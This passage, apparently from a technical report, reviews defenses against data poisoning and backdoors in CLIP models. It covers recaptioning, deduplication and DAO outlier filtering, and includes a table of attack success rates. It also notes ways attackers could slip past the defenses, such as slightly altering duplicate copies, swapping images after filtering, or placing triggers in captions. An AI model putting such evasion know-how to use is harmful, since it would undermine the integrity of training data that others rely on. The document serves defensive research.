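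Builders of web datasets have other tools that may stop poisoned pairs before training. A common one is similarity filtering with an existing CLIP model, which catches many crude false captions but few pairs from the most careful attacks. Yang and colleagues say the best threshold differs between attacks and is hard to set in advance. If an attacker replaces an image after the builder has filtered the list, the filter has to run again on the downloaded images.

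Removing duplicates should help against targeted poisoning, which often repeats one photo with many captions, but it should do little against a backdoor whose trigger appears on many different photos. An attacker can evade a search for exact duplicates by changing each copy slightly, so the search would have to compare what the images show. The 798 birthday cakes show that even a widely used dataset can contain large groups of near-copies.

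Synthetic recaptioning uses a model to write a new caption for each image. It goes further than RoCLIP, which can only choose from existing captions. If the new caption replaces the original, a dog photo labeled "a ripe banana" gets a description of a dog instead. This defense likely has three weaknesses. A label-consistent backdoor would survive because its captions already match the images. A builder who keeps some original captions to preserve variety would also keep some of the poison. And the captioning model might respond to the trigger, especially if it uses a poisoned CLIP encoder. No published experiment appears to measure how much of an attack remains after a poisoned dataset is recaptioned.

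Researchers have better evidence on detection. The method of Huang and colleagues, published at ICLR 2025, first trains an ordinary CLIP model on the untrusted data. It then compares each image's vector with those of a random batch of 2,048 pairs. In the simpler of their two best scores, $d_k(x)$ is the distance from a vector x to its k-th nearest neighbor, with k = 16, and the score of an image q is

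$$s(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its k nearest neighbors. An ordinary image is about as far from its neighbors as they are from theirs, so its score is near 1. Suppose a triggered image lies 0.9 from its 16th neighbor, while the same distance is 0.3 for each of its neighbors. Its score is 3, which marks it as an outlier. The other score, DAO, also adjusts for how the vectors spread out around each neighbor.

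This method may suit large datasets because it works best when poison is rare. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a triggered image rarely has another one nearby to make it look normal. With 300 poisoned pairs in 400 million, the average is 0.0015. On Conceptual 12M, DAO still ranked a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one at least 99.5% of the time for five of the six triggers in the earlier table. For the label-consistent backdoor, the figure fell from 97.1% on the smaller dataset to 89.7%.

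Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of their 2.3 million pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new models on the rest. They also retested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on the unfiltered data. The last column shows results with added unimodal losses that use a neighbor pool, similar to SafeCLIP's. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Plain CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtering | Filtering and unimodal losses |
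|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 230 (0.01%) | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 1,610 (0.07%) | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 2,300 (0.1%) | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 2,300 (0.1%) | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 2,300 (0.1%) | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Targeted poisoning | 230 (0.01%) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

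The results for RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are much worse than their designers reported at a similar dataset size. The Blended trigger here was a cartoon cat, and other defenses have also done worse against overlays with a clear structure than against noise. The targeted attack used a single photo, so 100% means one success and 0% means one failure. That row shows the two defenses can fail, but not how often.

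The last two columns are the best available evidence that cleaning and augmentation-based losses work well together. Adding the unimodal losses raised average ImageNet accuracy over nine attacks from 16.4% to 17.6% and reduced the success rate of the photo-filter attack from 9.6% to 0.3%. Unimodal losses did not stop most backdoors when the poison was still in the data, so the filtering probably provided most of the protection. Huang and colleagues suggest that RoCLIP or SafeCLIP could also be used to train on the filtered data, but did not test this.

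Detection would take little compute at web scale. It took 15 minutes on four GPUs for Conceptual Captions, and at that rate 400 million pairs would take about 170 GPU-hours. But the defense also requires training one model on the untrusted data and then another on the filtered data, which could double the compute needed for pretraining. A smaller first model would reduce this, but small models also learn backdoors less readily, so the poisoned images might not stand out.

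The filter also has to leave very few poisoned pairs behind. At the threshold that catches 95% of the patch images, the filter flags only 0.28% of the clean pairs, or about 1.1 million out of 400 million, but misses 15 of 300 poisoned ones. For the label-consistent backdoor, reaching the same detection rate requires discarding 11% of the clean data. The filter scores each pair using only the image's vector, so it would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger is in the caption and whose images are ordinary photos.
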